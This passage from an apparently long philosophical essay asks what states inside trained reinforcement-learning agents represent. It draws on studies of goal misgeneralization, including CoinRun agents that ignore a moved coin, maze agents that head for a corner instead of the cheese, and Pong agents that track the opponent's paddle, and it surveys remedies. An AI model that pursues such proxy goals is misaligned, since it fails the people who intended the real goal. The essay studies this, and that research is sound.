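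The verdicts below are about what *h* = "left" means in each network. For accounts that rely on use or on a chosen standard of success, the verdicts are based on the assumption that people use the networks to find apples.

| Account | Rewarded for the apple | Rewarded for the lit door | Trained to copy | Assembled by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information that makes something certain | lamp left | lamp left | lamp left | lamp left |
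| Recruitment by learning (Dretske, 1988) | lamp or apple left | lamp left | lamp left, or teacher goes left | nothing |
| Stabilised functions | apple left | lamp left | teacher goes left | nothing yet |
| Success semantics | apple left | apple left | apple left | apple left |
| Deployment functions | apple left | apple left | apple left | apple left |
| Forward-looking content, frozen weights | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

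Reward makes a difference only in the second and third rows, which depend on training. For the first two networks, Millikan's theory gives the same result as stabilised functions. On Neander's theory, the content is the lamp for both, if the game lights the lamp before hiding the apple. The intentional stance isn't in the table, but it has to treat all four networks alike because they behave alike.

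Butlin's account of goals divides the networks differently from the rows. If the networks had to choose their steps down the corridor, the first two would have goals, but the copy and the chance-built network would not, since he accepts that Swampman isn't an agent when it first appears.

The copy is the most instructive of the four, because its content depends on its teacher. Suppose its teacher is replaced by one who can see through the doors and always picks the one with the apple. The labels now match the apple in every episode and the lamp in 95%, and the copy still learns to follow the lamp, because that is the best it can do from what it sees. On Shea's account, its *h* is then plausibly about the apple, although the copy was never rewarded for finding it. So a label can tie a state to the apple just as firmly as a reward can. On the historical accounts, content depends on what the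 feedback depended on, and reward is only one way to make feedback depend on something. This is also the best reply to Cojocariu. A copy's link to the apple does run through its teacher, but how firm that link is depends on whether the teacher tracks apples or only lamps.

Shea's version also allows the chance-built network to acquire a function later. He imagines two monkeys created by lightning in a swamp, one that reaches for grapes and one that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first neither is right or wrong, because nothing in its past favours one way of reaching over the other. Over time, getting grapes helps to sustain the first monkey's habit, and nothing similar happens with the second. The same could happen with the network if someone switched on the apple reward and let its weights change. Its first successful episodes might not alter its behaviour, since following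 the lamp is already the best policy. But from then on feedback would be part of the reason it kept to that policy, and being misled by the lamp would begin to count as a mistake. If its weights stayed frozen, it could find apples for years and *h* would still mean nothing on this account, unless one follows the conference abstract and counts the people who use the network.

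## Failures outside training conditions

A network with frozen weights can keep doing what training rewarded after the reason for the reward is gone. Animals do something similar, and philosophers' standard example is again the frog. In a pond, nearly all the small dark things that move past a frog are flies, but it will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past.

### The frog and the pellet

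Flies and pellets both set off the brain state that triggers the frog's tongue. If that state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or pellets, which is the disjunction problem again. Saying that the state is about its usual cause doesn't solve the problem, because a frog moved to a laboratory would have a state about pellets once it had seen enough of them, and snapping at them would become correct. Saying that the state is about its cause in good conditions doesn't solve it either. A pellet in bright light sets off the state, so the conditions would have to count as bad just because of the pellets, which assumes that the state is about flies.

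The problem probably gets worse as models get larger. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof that the number of possible chance correlations between a model's activations and properties of the world grows with the model's size, and each correlation adds another alternative to what a state could represent.

The *distance problem* arises even when nothing goes wrong. A fly reflects light, which forms an image on the frog's retina, and the retina signals the brain. The frog then snaps, swallows the fly and gets nourishment. The brain state correlates with every link in this chain, so it could be about the retinal image, the fly or the nourishment. For the two-door agent, the links are the pixels, the lamp, the apple and the reward of 1.

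The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a representation's *target*, the thing it is aimed at on a given occasion, from its content. An error is a mismatch between the two. When a frog in the laboratory snaps at a pellet, the target is plainly the pellet, so the dispute is over the content of the frog's representation.

Millikan bases the content of the frog's state on how the frog uses it. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing in front of them was food, so the state means something like "frog food there", and it is false when the thing is a pellet. This answers the disjunction problem, because snapping at pellets never fed a frog. It also answers the distance problem, because a fly-shaped image on the retina helped the frog only when there was a fly in front of it.

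On Neander's theory, the frog's state means "small, dark, moving thing", because its visual system was selected for responding to such things. That content is true of the pellet. It is a single property that flies and pellets share, not the disjunction "fly or pellet". The frog swallows something useless, but its vision has worked as it should. It would misrepresent only if its vision malfunctioned, for example if an injury made it snap at a large stone.

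The two theories agree about what triggers the frog's snap and what feeds the frog, so observing more frogs won't settle the dispute. Neander can point out that scientists explain how the frog catches prey by the size, shape and movement of what it sees. Millikan can point out that this doesn't explain why frogs still snap, which they do because snapping gets them fed. Both are good explanations, but of different things, and it isn't obvious that "content" has to serve both.

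Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, reject the whole approach because the flies that fed past generations have no causal role inside today's frog, and only an outside observer could know about them. Like Wu, they want failure to count within the system itself, so they hold that a state is supposed to indicate something only if the system can find out that the state was wrong. A feedforward network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old" can't find this out. From its own perspective, they write, the network "just correctly indicated the presence of wrinkles".

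By Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's test, most game agents are never wrong, because they have no expectations to check. But the test seems to confuse being wrong with being able to discover it. Someone who takes a rope for a snake and runs away is wrong even if they never look back. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya allow for this by requiring only that the person *could* recognise the mistake, but then the mistake doesn't consist in recognising it.

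### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave game agents the equivalent of the pellet that a frog snaps at as if it were a fly. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place.

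The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

An agent running right will hit some coins by accident, so the rates need to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%, so the 59% is almost no evidence that the agent was after coins. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view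 behind it. Armstrong and colleagues work for a company that was presenting its own remedy, but this part of their paper agrees with the original result. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

The crude policy shows that an agent can run right without any state that specifies where to go. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent didn't need a state that registered the coin's direction, and the tendency to go right could be built into the weights. Running right therefore doesn't establish that the agent falsely believed the coin was at the right-hand end, or that it had a true belief about where the end was and was trying to get there.

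Two of the accounts support this third reading. On Dretske's 1981 definition, a signal can't carry the information that the coin is on the right if that was already certain, as it was in training. Millikan's theory limits content to conditions that vary with the representation, and in training the coin was always at the end. Only Ramsey's original remark, taken literally, makes going right itself a belief that the coin is on the right, since going right is useful if and only if the coin is there.

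The agent needs states for things that vary, such as where the lava is, and it evidently still tracked these after the coin had moved. It must also respond in some way to reaching the end of the level, and the researchers examined its internals to study this response.

### The value of a wall

The training method used two connected networks, an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate serves as the baseline b in the reward update. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference.

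In a further test, the levels had an end wall that the agent could walk through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached this wall, it went through and kept going right, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. So the critic had learned to value the place beside the wall, and the actor had learned to go right. Anyone who asks what "the agent" believed about the coin therefore has to specify whether they mean the actor or the critic.

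The critic's high estimate at a wall with no coin resembles the frog's response to a pellet. On a current-correlation account, the estimate is about the wall once the coin has moved, because it still correlates with the wall and no longer with the reward, so it is true. On Neander's theory, it is also true and about the wall, or about whatever feature of the wall the critic detects. On Millikan's theory, the consumer of the estimate is the training update, which needed estimates that matched the reward that followed. The high estimate therefore means that reward is near, which is false at a wall with no coin.

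It is unclear what success semantics implies here, because the critic's estimate doesn't guide the agent's moves. If it did, the agent would have stopped at the wall. The critic also has the clearest standard of correctness of any part of the agent, since its output is a number that can be checked against the reward.

### Cheese in the corner

In a second game, the agent is a mouse in a maze that earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and when they later moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a corner region, which they widened from 1 to 16 squares across. As the region grew, the agents reached the cheese more often when it was moved, but they still used the region's location as a guide until the region was quite large.

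Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, analysed one of these networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. They ran it on about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere and a fork where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model correctly predicted 82.4% of its choices from three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for path length, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby draws the agent towards it.

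The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers looked at them and found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. Because the move sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place, the channels must carry something besides its position, but the position seems to matter most.

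Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value could redirect the agent, which then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. With the cheese removed, the agent's average probability per step (a geometric mean) of heading straight for the chosen square was 0.647 on 13-by-13 mazes when one channel was edited, and 0.695 when all 11 were. An agent choosing at random among its five actions would score 0.2. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of registering cheese.

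Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese wherever it is, but the agent sometimes goes to the corner instead. When they copied in activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored that location too. The cheese state therefore seems to be accurate in many of the mazes where the agent fails, and the failure comes from how the later layers use it.

The accounts agree more about these channels than about anything in CoinRun. The channels carry information about the cheese's position, and acting on them earns reward if the cheese is where they indicate. In training the cheese moved around within its region, so its position varied with the activations, as Millikan requires. On Neander's theory the content is something like "cheese-coloured patch there", and in these mazes the patch is where the cheese is. If an edit makes the channels indicate an empty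 square, the state is false on every account except the one that ties content to present correlations.

During training the cheese was always at the top right, so most positions in the grid never registered it, and an activation for the bottom left has no history of its own. But the network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every position, and the weights trained to detect cheese in the corner also detect it at the bottom left. The activation there has a derived function in Millikan's sense, as does an octopus's pattern that no octopus has shown before.

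The agent's tendency to head for the corner is harder to interpret. Adding a certain pattern of activations made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make this less likely. On Neander's theory, a state that draws the agent there would mean "corner that way", which is true. On Millikan's, it would mean "cheese near the corner", because that was why going there led to reward. The same network would then represent the cheese as being in two places at once. This is possible, since people have similar conflicts when two lines look unequal but they know from measuring that the lines are the same length. But nothing in the experiment requires it, and Neander's reading gives a simpler description of this network, in which it registers both places correctly and distance affects which one the agent heads for.

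### Paddles, colours and shapes

More recent work has found similar shortcuts in ordinary training, where no one planted them deliberately. In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes agents that learned to estimate the ball's position from the height of the opponent's paddle. They play perfectly until the opponent behaves differently, and then they miss. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), agents systematically fail on simplified versions of their training games, with changed colours or easier play, whichever algorithm trained them. People adapt to such changes easily, so the drop in score can't be due to a harder task.

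Pong is similar to the two-door game, with the opponent's paddle as the lamp and the ball as the apple. Suppose the opponent stops moving, and the agent's state follows the opponent's paddle while the ball goes past. If this state is an "estimate of the ball's position", as it was described in 2025, it is now false. It is also false under success semantics and Millikan's theory, because the agent's moves only ever succeeded when its paddle met the ball. Under a current-correlation account, the state is about the opponent's paddle and is true.

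It is not entirely clear what Neander's theory implies here. During training, the ball's movement caused the opponent's paddle to move, so the state was probably about the ball, as *h* was about the apple when the program hid the apple before it lit the lamp. But once the opponent stops following the ball, the state receives no information about the ball.

The candidates can also be two features of one object. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. The follow-up *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a 5-by-5 maze without dead ends, in which trained agents took 4 steps on average to reach an object. An agent moving at random took 96, but still usually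 reached one before time ran out. A preference between objects therefore means little unless the agent also reaches them efficiently.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such preferences can be predicted from training. They trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Many agents then went through a second stage with a different object. Each agent faced all 276 pairings of 24 objects, 100 times each. The objects included a colour and shapes the agent had never seen. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score, and in about 90% of the pairings they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

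Shape mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow line. Brown and Young explain the pattern with a model in which the network learns to value some features faster than others. Write φ for the list of an object's features, with a 1 for each colour or shape it has and a 0 for the rest, and S for a table of how readily the network learns each feature. If an agent starts from nothing and trains on goal g, the value of another object o, as a share of the goal's value, is

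$$\frac{V(o)}{V(g)} = \frac{\phi_o \cdot S S^{T} \phi_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g \rVert^2}$$

Suppose S gives every shape a weight of 2 and every colour a weight of 1, with no links between features. After training on red crosses, a blue cross has 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring has 1/5. Because only red crosses were rewarded, the network's own tendencies determined how the value was split between "red" and "cross".

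The full model has 57 parameters for 298 agents. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. But they used only one type of network and one random starting point for each training history, so the preference for shape may not hold with other networks or starting points.

They also found that goals from the first stage persist. An agent that learned to find blue crosses and then red rings would tend to keep some attraction to crosses. This is awkward for the rule that only recent selection fixes a function, since a state for crosses would have lost its function while still steering the agent. The state would keep its function under a rule that also counts older selection.

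### What reward leaves open

One version of CoinRun's training program could give a reward of 10 for touching the coin, and another could give 10 for reaching the end of the level, where the coin is placed during training. Both versions would give the same reward at the same step in every training level. The weight update uses the reward only as a number, so two runs with the same random seed, one with each version, would make the same changes to the weights. The resulting agents would be identical and would behave the same way when the coin is moved.

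Training reward alone can't distinguish between features that always occurred together in training. On an account based on history, the states of two identical networks can still have different functions if one was rewarded for the apple and the other for the lit door. But that difference lies entirely in the training program, so it doesn't help predict what either agent will do next. That depends on which feature the network found easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that occur more often.

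In their third game, for example, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was useful. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The agent found both keys and chests competently, so it would be odd to call this a false belief. If anything went wrong inside the agent, it was in what it pursued.

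Training can separate two features only if it includes situations in which they differ. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. This is a surprisingly small share, since a policy that always runs right and gets 55.5% of the moved coins by luck would lose only about 0.9% of the available reward (0.02 × 0.445). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins placed anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues instead relied on feedback after training. Their method compared unrewarded test levels with the training levels and proposed two reward rules, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then picked the right one, which takes a single bit of information, and after further training the agent got the coin in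 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary, so others can't easily check it.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may not be enough to stop an agent learning the substitute. Suppose the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels, and the return from each level is between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the substitute then loses at most α on average. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, that agent is good enough for training to stop. In their mazes, ordinary training failed until about 10% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, but in a game where the cheese could be on or off a dish, 1% of distinguishing levels was enough.

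One proposed remedy is to train the agent on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese falls furthest short when the cheese has been moved, so it sees many more of those levels. The strongest version of this method worked at every share of moved-cheese levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. When there were none, it worked only if the program that edited levels could create some.

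Each of these remedies rules out one rival content but leaves others. An agent trained with coins all over the level has learned to respond to coins rather than to the right-hand end, but it may be responding to a round yellow shape, which every coin in the game has. Testing has the same limit. The permeable wall test showed that the actor wasn't heading for the wall, but not whether it was heading for the edge of the level or just to the right. Further tests can narrow down what a state responds to as precisely as we like. They help less with the distance problem, for the same reason that watching more frogs helps little with it.

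### The lamp over the empty door

If we freeze the two-door agent's weights and change the game so that the lamp always lights over the empty door, unit *h* still stores the lamp's side, and the agent still goes through the door on that side. It never finds the apple, and its return falls from 0.95 to 0.

Yet *h* now carries more information about the apple than it did in training, a full bit instead of 0.71. When *h* is "left", the apple is always on the right, and vice versa. A probe fitted in training to read the apple's side from *h* would now be wrong every time, but refitting it would make it right every time. The unit *g* is no worse an indicator than before, so an agent that chose by the wall's colour would still find the apple in 80% of episodes.

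| Account | What *h* = "left" means now | True or false | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current correlation | apple right | true | "left" now occurs only when the apple is on the right |
| Success semantics | apple left | false | going left finds the apple only if it is on the left |
| Consumer (Millikan) | apple left | false | in training, going left paid because the apple was there |
| Producer (Neander) | lamp left | true | training favoured the encoder for responding to the lamp |

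The last row assumes that the training game lit the lamp before it hid the apple. On a current-correlation account, *h* also means "lamp left", since it makes that equally certain, and nothing in the account favours one meaning over the other. On Dretske's strict definition, *h* carries information about the apple's side for the first time here, because the lamp's 5% error rate prevented it before.

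The account in the first row makes the agent's failure hard to understand. The agent has a state that correctly indicates where the apple is, and it was trained to find apples, yet it goes the wrong way every time. To explain this, we have to add that the agent treats "left" as a reason to go left because, in training, "left" went with apples on the left. The success and consumer accounts build this link into the content, so a false "apple left" explains the wrong turn directly. The producer account explains it in two steps, with a true "lamp left" and a habit, successful in training, of following the lamp.

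Those two explanations suggest different repairs. If *h* is false, the encoder should be changed to store the side opposite the lamp in *h*. If *h* is true, the picker should be changed to choose the door that *h* doesn't indicate. Either repair would raise the return to 1, higher than it ever was in training, because a lamp that is always wrong determines the correct door, while the lamp in training was right only 95% of the time.

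If the weights could change again, the reward update might make either repair, but only if the agent sometimes tried the other door. An agent that always followed the lamp would get a return of 0 every time, so its expected return would also fall to 0 and G − b would vanish. Suppose the agent does explore and the picker changes. For Neander, *h* = "left" means "lamp left" throughout. For Millikan, it starts as a false "apple left" and becomes a true "apple right" once enough rewards have come from going right. A current-correlation account assigns it the content "apple right" from the first episode with the reversed lamp, before the agent has found any apples there.

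## The intentional stance and predictions from behaviour

On Dennett's account, we can correctly ascribe beliefs and desires to the two-door agent if doing so predicts its choices well enough, even if none of its activation states match those beliefs and desires.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In 1971 Dennett described three strategies an opponent could use to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the opponent uses the laws of nature to trace the input through the circuits until the machine prints a reply. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. From the *design stance*, the opponent relies on what each part is for and assumes it works, as people do when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin. An opponent who had the program could follow its instructions to the next move without knowing anything about transistors.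 From the *intentional stance*, the opponent ascribes goals and information to the computer, works out the most rational move given both, and expects that move.

Prediction takes less work from the design stance than from the physical stance, and less still from the intentional stance, but each step adds a way to be wrong. Design-stance predictions fail when a part breaks, and only the physical stance can predict a breakdown. Intentional-stance predictions also fail when the program is badly designed and does not find the best move. Dennett treated the choice between stances as practical. The same person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

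A trained network fits this scheme awkwardly. The equivalent of the physical stance is easy to take, since anyone who has the weights can run the network on a position and read off its move. The design stance is harder because nobody designed the parts, and much of the work with probes and edits is an attempt to recover a description of how they function. In 1971 the main reason for taking the intentional stance towards a chess computer was that no other way of predicting its moves was manageable. That reason is weak for a network that researchers can copy and run, so the stance has to be justified by how much it shortens the description of what the network does.

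On this account, training on reward gives an observer reason to expect competence, but it doesn't make any particular ascription true. Dennett makes a similar point about natural selection by imagining visitors to a planet of unfamiliar creatures. If the creatures evolved by natural selection, the visitors can expect them to respond in ways that suit their needs, and can start guessing at their beliefs and desires straight away. But if an agent trained on a reward for coins runs past them, as the CoinRun agent did, "it wants the coin" is a poor basis for predicting its behaviour.

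### A belief that no line of code contains

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program with the words "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the tendency came from the program's computations as a whole, and nothing in it amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out. Such a tendency could arise in a program that scores positions partly by how many squares its pieces attack, because the queen attacks the most.

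The other accounts have trouble explaining this belief. A researcher might well succeed in fitting a probe for "the queen will move within five moves", but the probe would decode a forecast about one position. Both Dretske's 1981 definition and Millikan's theory need a state that varies with what it is about, and the general belief is the same in every game, so no state varies with it.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues against Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if the pattern visible in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that many small processes can together produce the order in behaviour, though none of them has the same pattern. Good rules can also govern a system without appearing anywhere inside it, as principles of aerodynamics govern the shape of a bird's wing.

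Dennett still thinks internal states matter. He wrote in 1971 that a theorist who calls some inner event a signal or a message "takes out a loan of intelligence", because a signal needs something to read it. The theorist repays the loan by explaining the reader as a mechanism that doesn't understand anything. Dennett recommended this approach as the most promising way to study internal design, and it fairly describes the Sokoban research. The researchers called a pattern of activations a plan, and then had to show how the rest of the network turns that pattern into pushes.

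### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* makes the idea of a good description exact by counting bits. Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots, each showing five black bars with random noise added, ranging from very little in one frame to enough in another to hide the bars completely. Describing a frame dot by dot, which he calls the bit map, takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found it.

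If noise reverses 25% of the dots, an efficient code can specify the corrections in 900 × H(0.25), or about 730 bits, so "five bars, with these exceptions" is still shorter than the bit map. Giving the position of each of the 225 reversed dots separately would take nearly 10 bits per dot, or about 2,200 in all, which is longer than the bit map. If noise reverses half the dots, even the best code is no shorter than the bit map, so no pattern remains.

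In the two-door game, the agent's choices over 1,000 episodes form a random string of lefts and rights, and no description of that string alone can be expected to take fewer than 1,000 bits. The pattern is in how the choices relate to the rooms, so the observer also needs a record of the rooms. The table shows the corrections still needed with each description, excluding the few bits it takes to state the description itself.

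| Description of the agent | What the observer has on record | Bits of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None, list every choice | nothing | 1,000 |
| Wants the apple and takes the wall's colour as its sign | the wall's colours | 778 |
| Wants the apple and knows where it is | the apple's sides | 286 |
| Wants the apple and takes the lamp as its sign | the lamp's sides | 0 |
| Goes to lit doors | the lamp's sides | 0 |

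The 286 bits are 1,000 × H(0.05), the number needed to mark which 50 episodes had a misleading lamp. "Wants the apple and knows where it is" therefore describes a real pattern, although it credits the agent with knowledge that it lacks. If we credit the agent with a fallible belief instead, we need no corrections. Dennett makes the same point about a man who earns rewards for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. If a visual illusion makes two equal lines look unequal, he will choose the one that looks longer, so an observer has to predict his choice from what he believes.

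The last two rows tie, although only one of them includes a desire. An example from the same paper suggests how to separate them. A mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose for food. If it has learned only those movements, it should jab its nose into empty air when the bar is moved an inch further away. We don't expect that, because we assume the mouse wants the food and will take a fifth step.

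The corresponding change to the two-door game is to put the lamp over the empty door. A system that wants the apple and can learn from failure should soon stop trusting the lamp, but the frozen agent goes to the lit door every time. One could truthfully add that the agent forgets everything between episodes, but this would lengthen the description without predicting anything that "goes to lit doors" doesn't. Dennett says that as an observer finds more failures of rationality, intentional predictions get more cumbersome until the observer ends up taking the design stance. An observer of the two-door agent would reach that point almost at once.

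The intentional stance works better in chess, even though it seldom picks out a single move. Dennett estimates that it usually eliminates only about 90% of the legal moves. If a position has 30 legal moves, that leaves 3, and recording the choice takes 1.6 bits instead of 4.9.

A network's weights also describe its behaviour perfectly. Five million weights of 32 bits each take 160 million bits. For an agent with four possible moves, listing each move takes 2 bits, so after 80 million moves the weights are shorter than the list. The description "It wants the boxes on the targets" takes perhaps a hundred bits but gets many moves wrong. Both descriptions qualify as real patterns by Dennett's 1991 definition, and he thinks the choice between a compact, noisy pattern and a longer, cleaner one depends on how serious errors are for the observer and how much effort calculation takes. He illustrates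 this with a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by one simple rule. Anyone can predict the computer perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who recognises it as a chess player can work out its likely next move in their head.

### What a probe adds

Suppose an observer has seen the two-door agent only in episodes where the lamp and the wall agree. "Takes the lamp as its sign" and "takes the wall as its sign" then predict every choice equally well. Flipping *h* changes which door the agent chooses and flipping *g* doesn't, so the observer can expect the agent to follow the lamp when the lamp and the wall disagree, before seeing such an episode. Evidence from inside the network thus helps to choose between ascriptions that fit the behaviour so far by indicating what the agent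 would do next. But if the agent then followed the wall, the observer would have to drop the lamp ascription, however cleanly the probe had read *h*.

A probe without an edit contributes less, because it decodes the lamp's side and the wall's colour equally well. A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If nothing in the corridor activations depended on the wall's colour, the agent couldn't choose by colour, and every ascription that has it doing so would be wrong. A linear probe's failure doesn't quite show this, since the colour could be encoded nonlinearly.

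In the 1971 paper, Dennett imagines a theory of someone's nervous system that would let us "read off" every proposition the person would assent to. He says that whether the theory has identified the person's beliefs or merely a set of "assent-inducers" depends on how consistent, reasonable and true the propositions are. By the same reasoning, a probe that predicted every push in Sokoban would have found a plan if the pushes made sense as a way to solve the level, and otherwise only something that induces pushes. This test applies to the whole pattern of behaviour, so it can't show which layer of the network holds the plan. Dennett also says that a successful intentional prediction doesn't confirm any particular picture of a system's design, so an agent's good play is no evidence that a probe will find a map of the board.

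The intentional stance answers one of the questions that the other accounts don't easily answer, but it has a drawback. If the agent ignores the wall, no good ascription will credit it with acting on the wall's colour, so *g* doesn't count as a representation even though a probe reads it perfectly. But in a sense *h* doesn't count either, because the agent as a whole takes the apple to be on the left, and *h* is just the part of the mechanism that a researcher would have to change to make the agent behave differently.

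### Agents, devices and degrees of goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two families of hypotheses. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* has a goal, and the observer predicts its outputs by working out the best action for that goal, with some allowance for error. If the two families start with equal odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

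$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities of the recorded outputs, averaged over all the agents and all the devices.

One test compared two explanations of how a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, either as a device or as an agent. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation made its movements nearly 300 million times as probable as the agent explanation did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was favoured by a factor of about 900. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because a device reacting only to the cell in front and its last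 move would hardly ever get there.

The calculation assumes that one of the two families is right, so the result only compares them with each other. For 100 random moves the result was 92% in favour of a device, even though both families predicted those moves slightly worse than guessing evenly among the four directions.

The verdict also depends on how the observer describes the devices. Suppose the agent plays 1,000 episodes of the two-door game, with the lamp on each side 500 times. If a device can have separate odds for each lamp position, the agent's record has a probability of (1/501)², or about 1 in 251,000, under the device description. Its probability is 1 in 1,001 under the description of agents that want the apple and pick the likelier door, with a single unknown error rate. The probability of "agent" is then 99.6%. But if the devices follow one rule, "go to the lit door", also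 with a single unknown error rate, the record is equally probable under both descriptions and the probability of "agent" is 50%. Orseau and colleagues accept this sort of dependence and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but measure a degree. The researcher chooses a decision D, the information s available when it is made, and a utility function U over outcomes. Then they consider a range of policies that pursue U with different levels of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision these policies have the form

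$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s])}$$

At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best option. The goal-directedness of the actual policy π is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts its choices than random guessing does:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\right]$$

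In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy predicts the mouse's moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

The two-door agent also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting the apple, because it always takes the better door given the lamp, and 0.69 for the goal of going to the lit door. If the researcher wrongly assumed that the agent sees the apple, its score for getting the apple would be 0.49, or 0.71 bits per episode. Over 1,000 episodes, this comes to the 714 bits saved by describing the agent as one that "wants the apple and knows where it is".

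If the lamp is always over the empty door, the agent never finds an apple but still scores 0.69 for getting the apple. Under this measure, a policy that reliably defeats a goal is as directed towards it as one that achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying the score by the sign of the policy's performance relative to a random policy would make such scores negative.

They also found that the goal that best fits an agent's behaviour can be narrower than its reward. In a small grid with a cliff, they computed optimal policies for rewards that covered between one and four squares at each edge of a corner. As the rewarded region grew, the policies scored lower for the actual reward, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of pursuing it. Their score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policies always headed for the nearest rewarded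 squares. An observer who saw only the behaviour would ascribe a desire for those squares, so on this approach the reward doesn't determine the agent's goal.

The score depends on which variables the researcher thinks to include, and it can change a great deal when the agent encounters different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network might avoid both problems, though they considered the method too immature in 2024. They hope to apply the measure to utility functions defined over a network's hidden states, which would make it depend on more than behaviour.

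### A Craftax agent with no goal to decode

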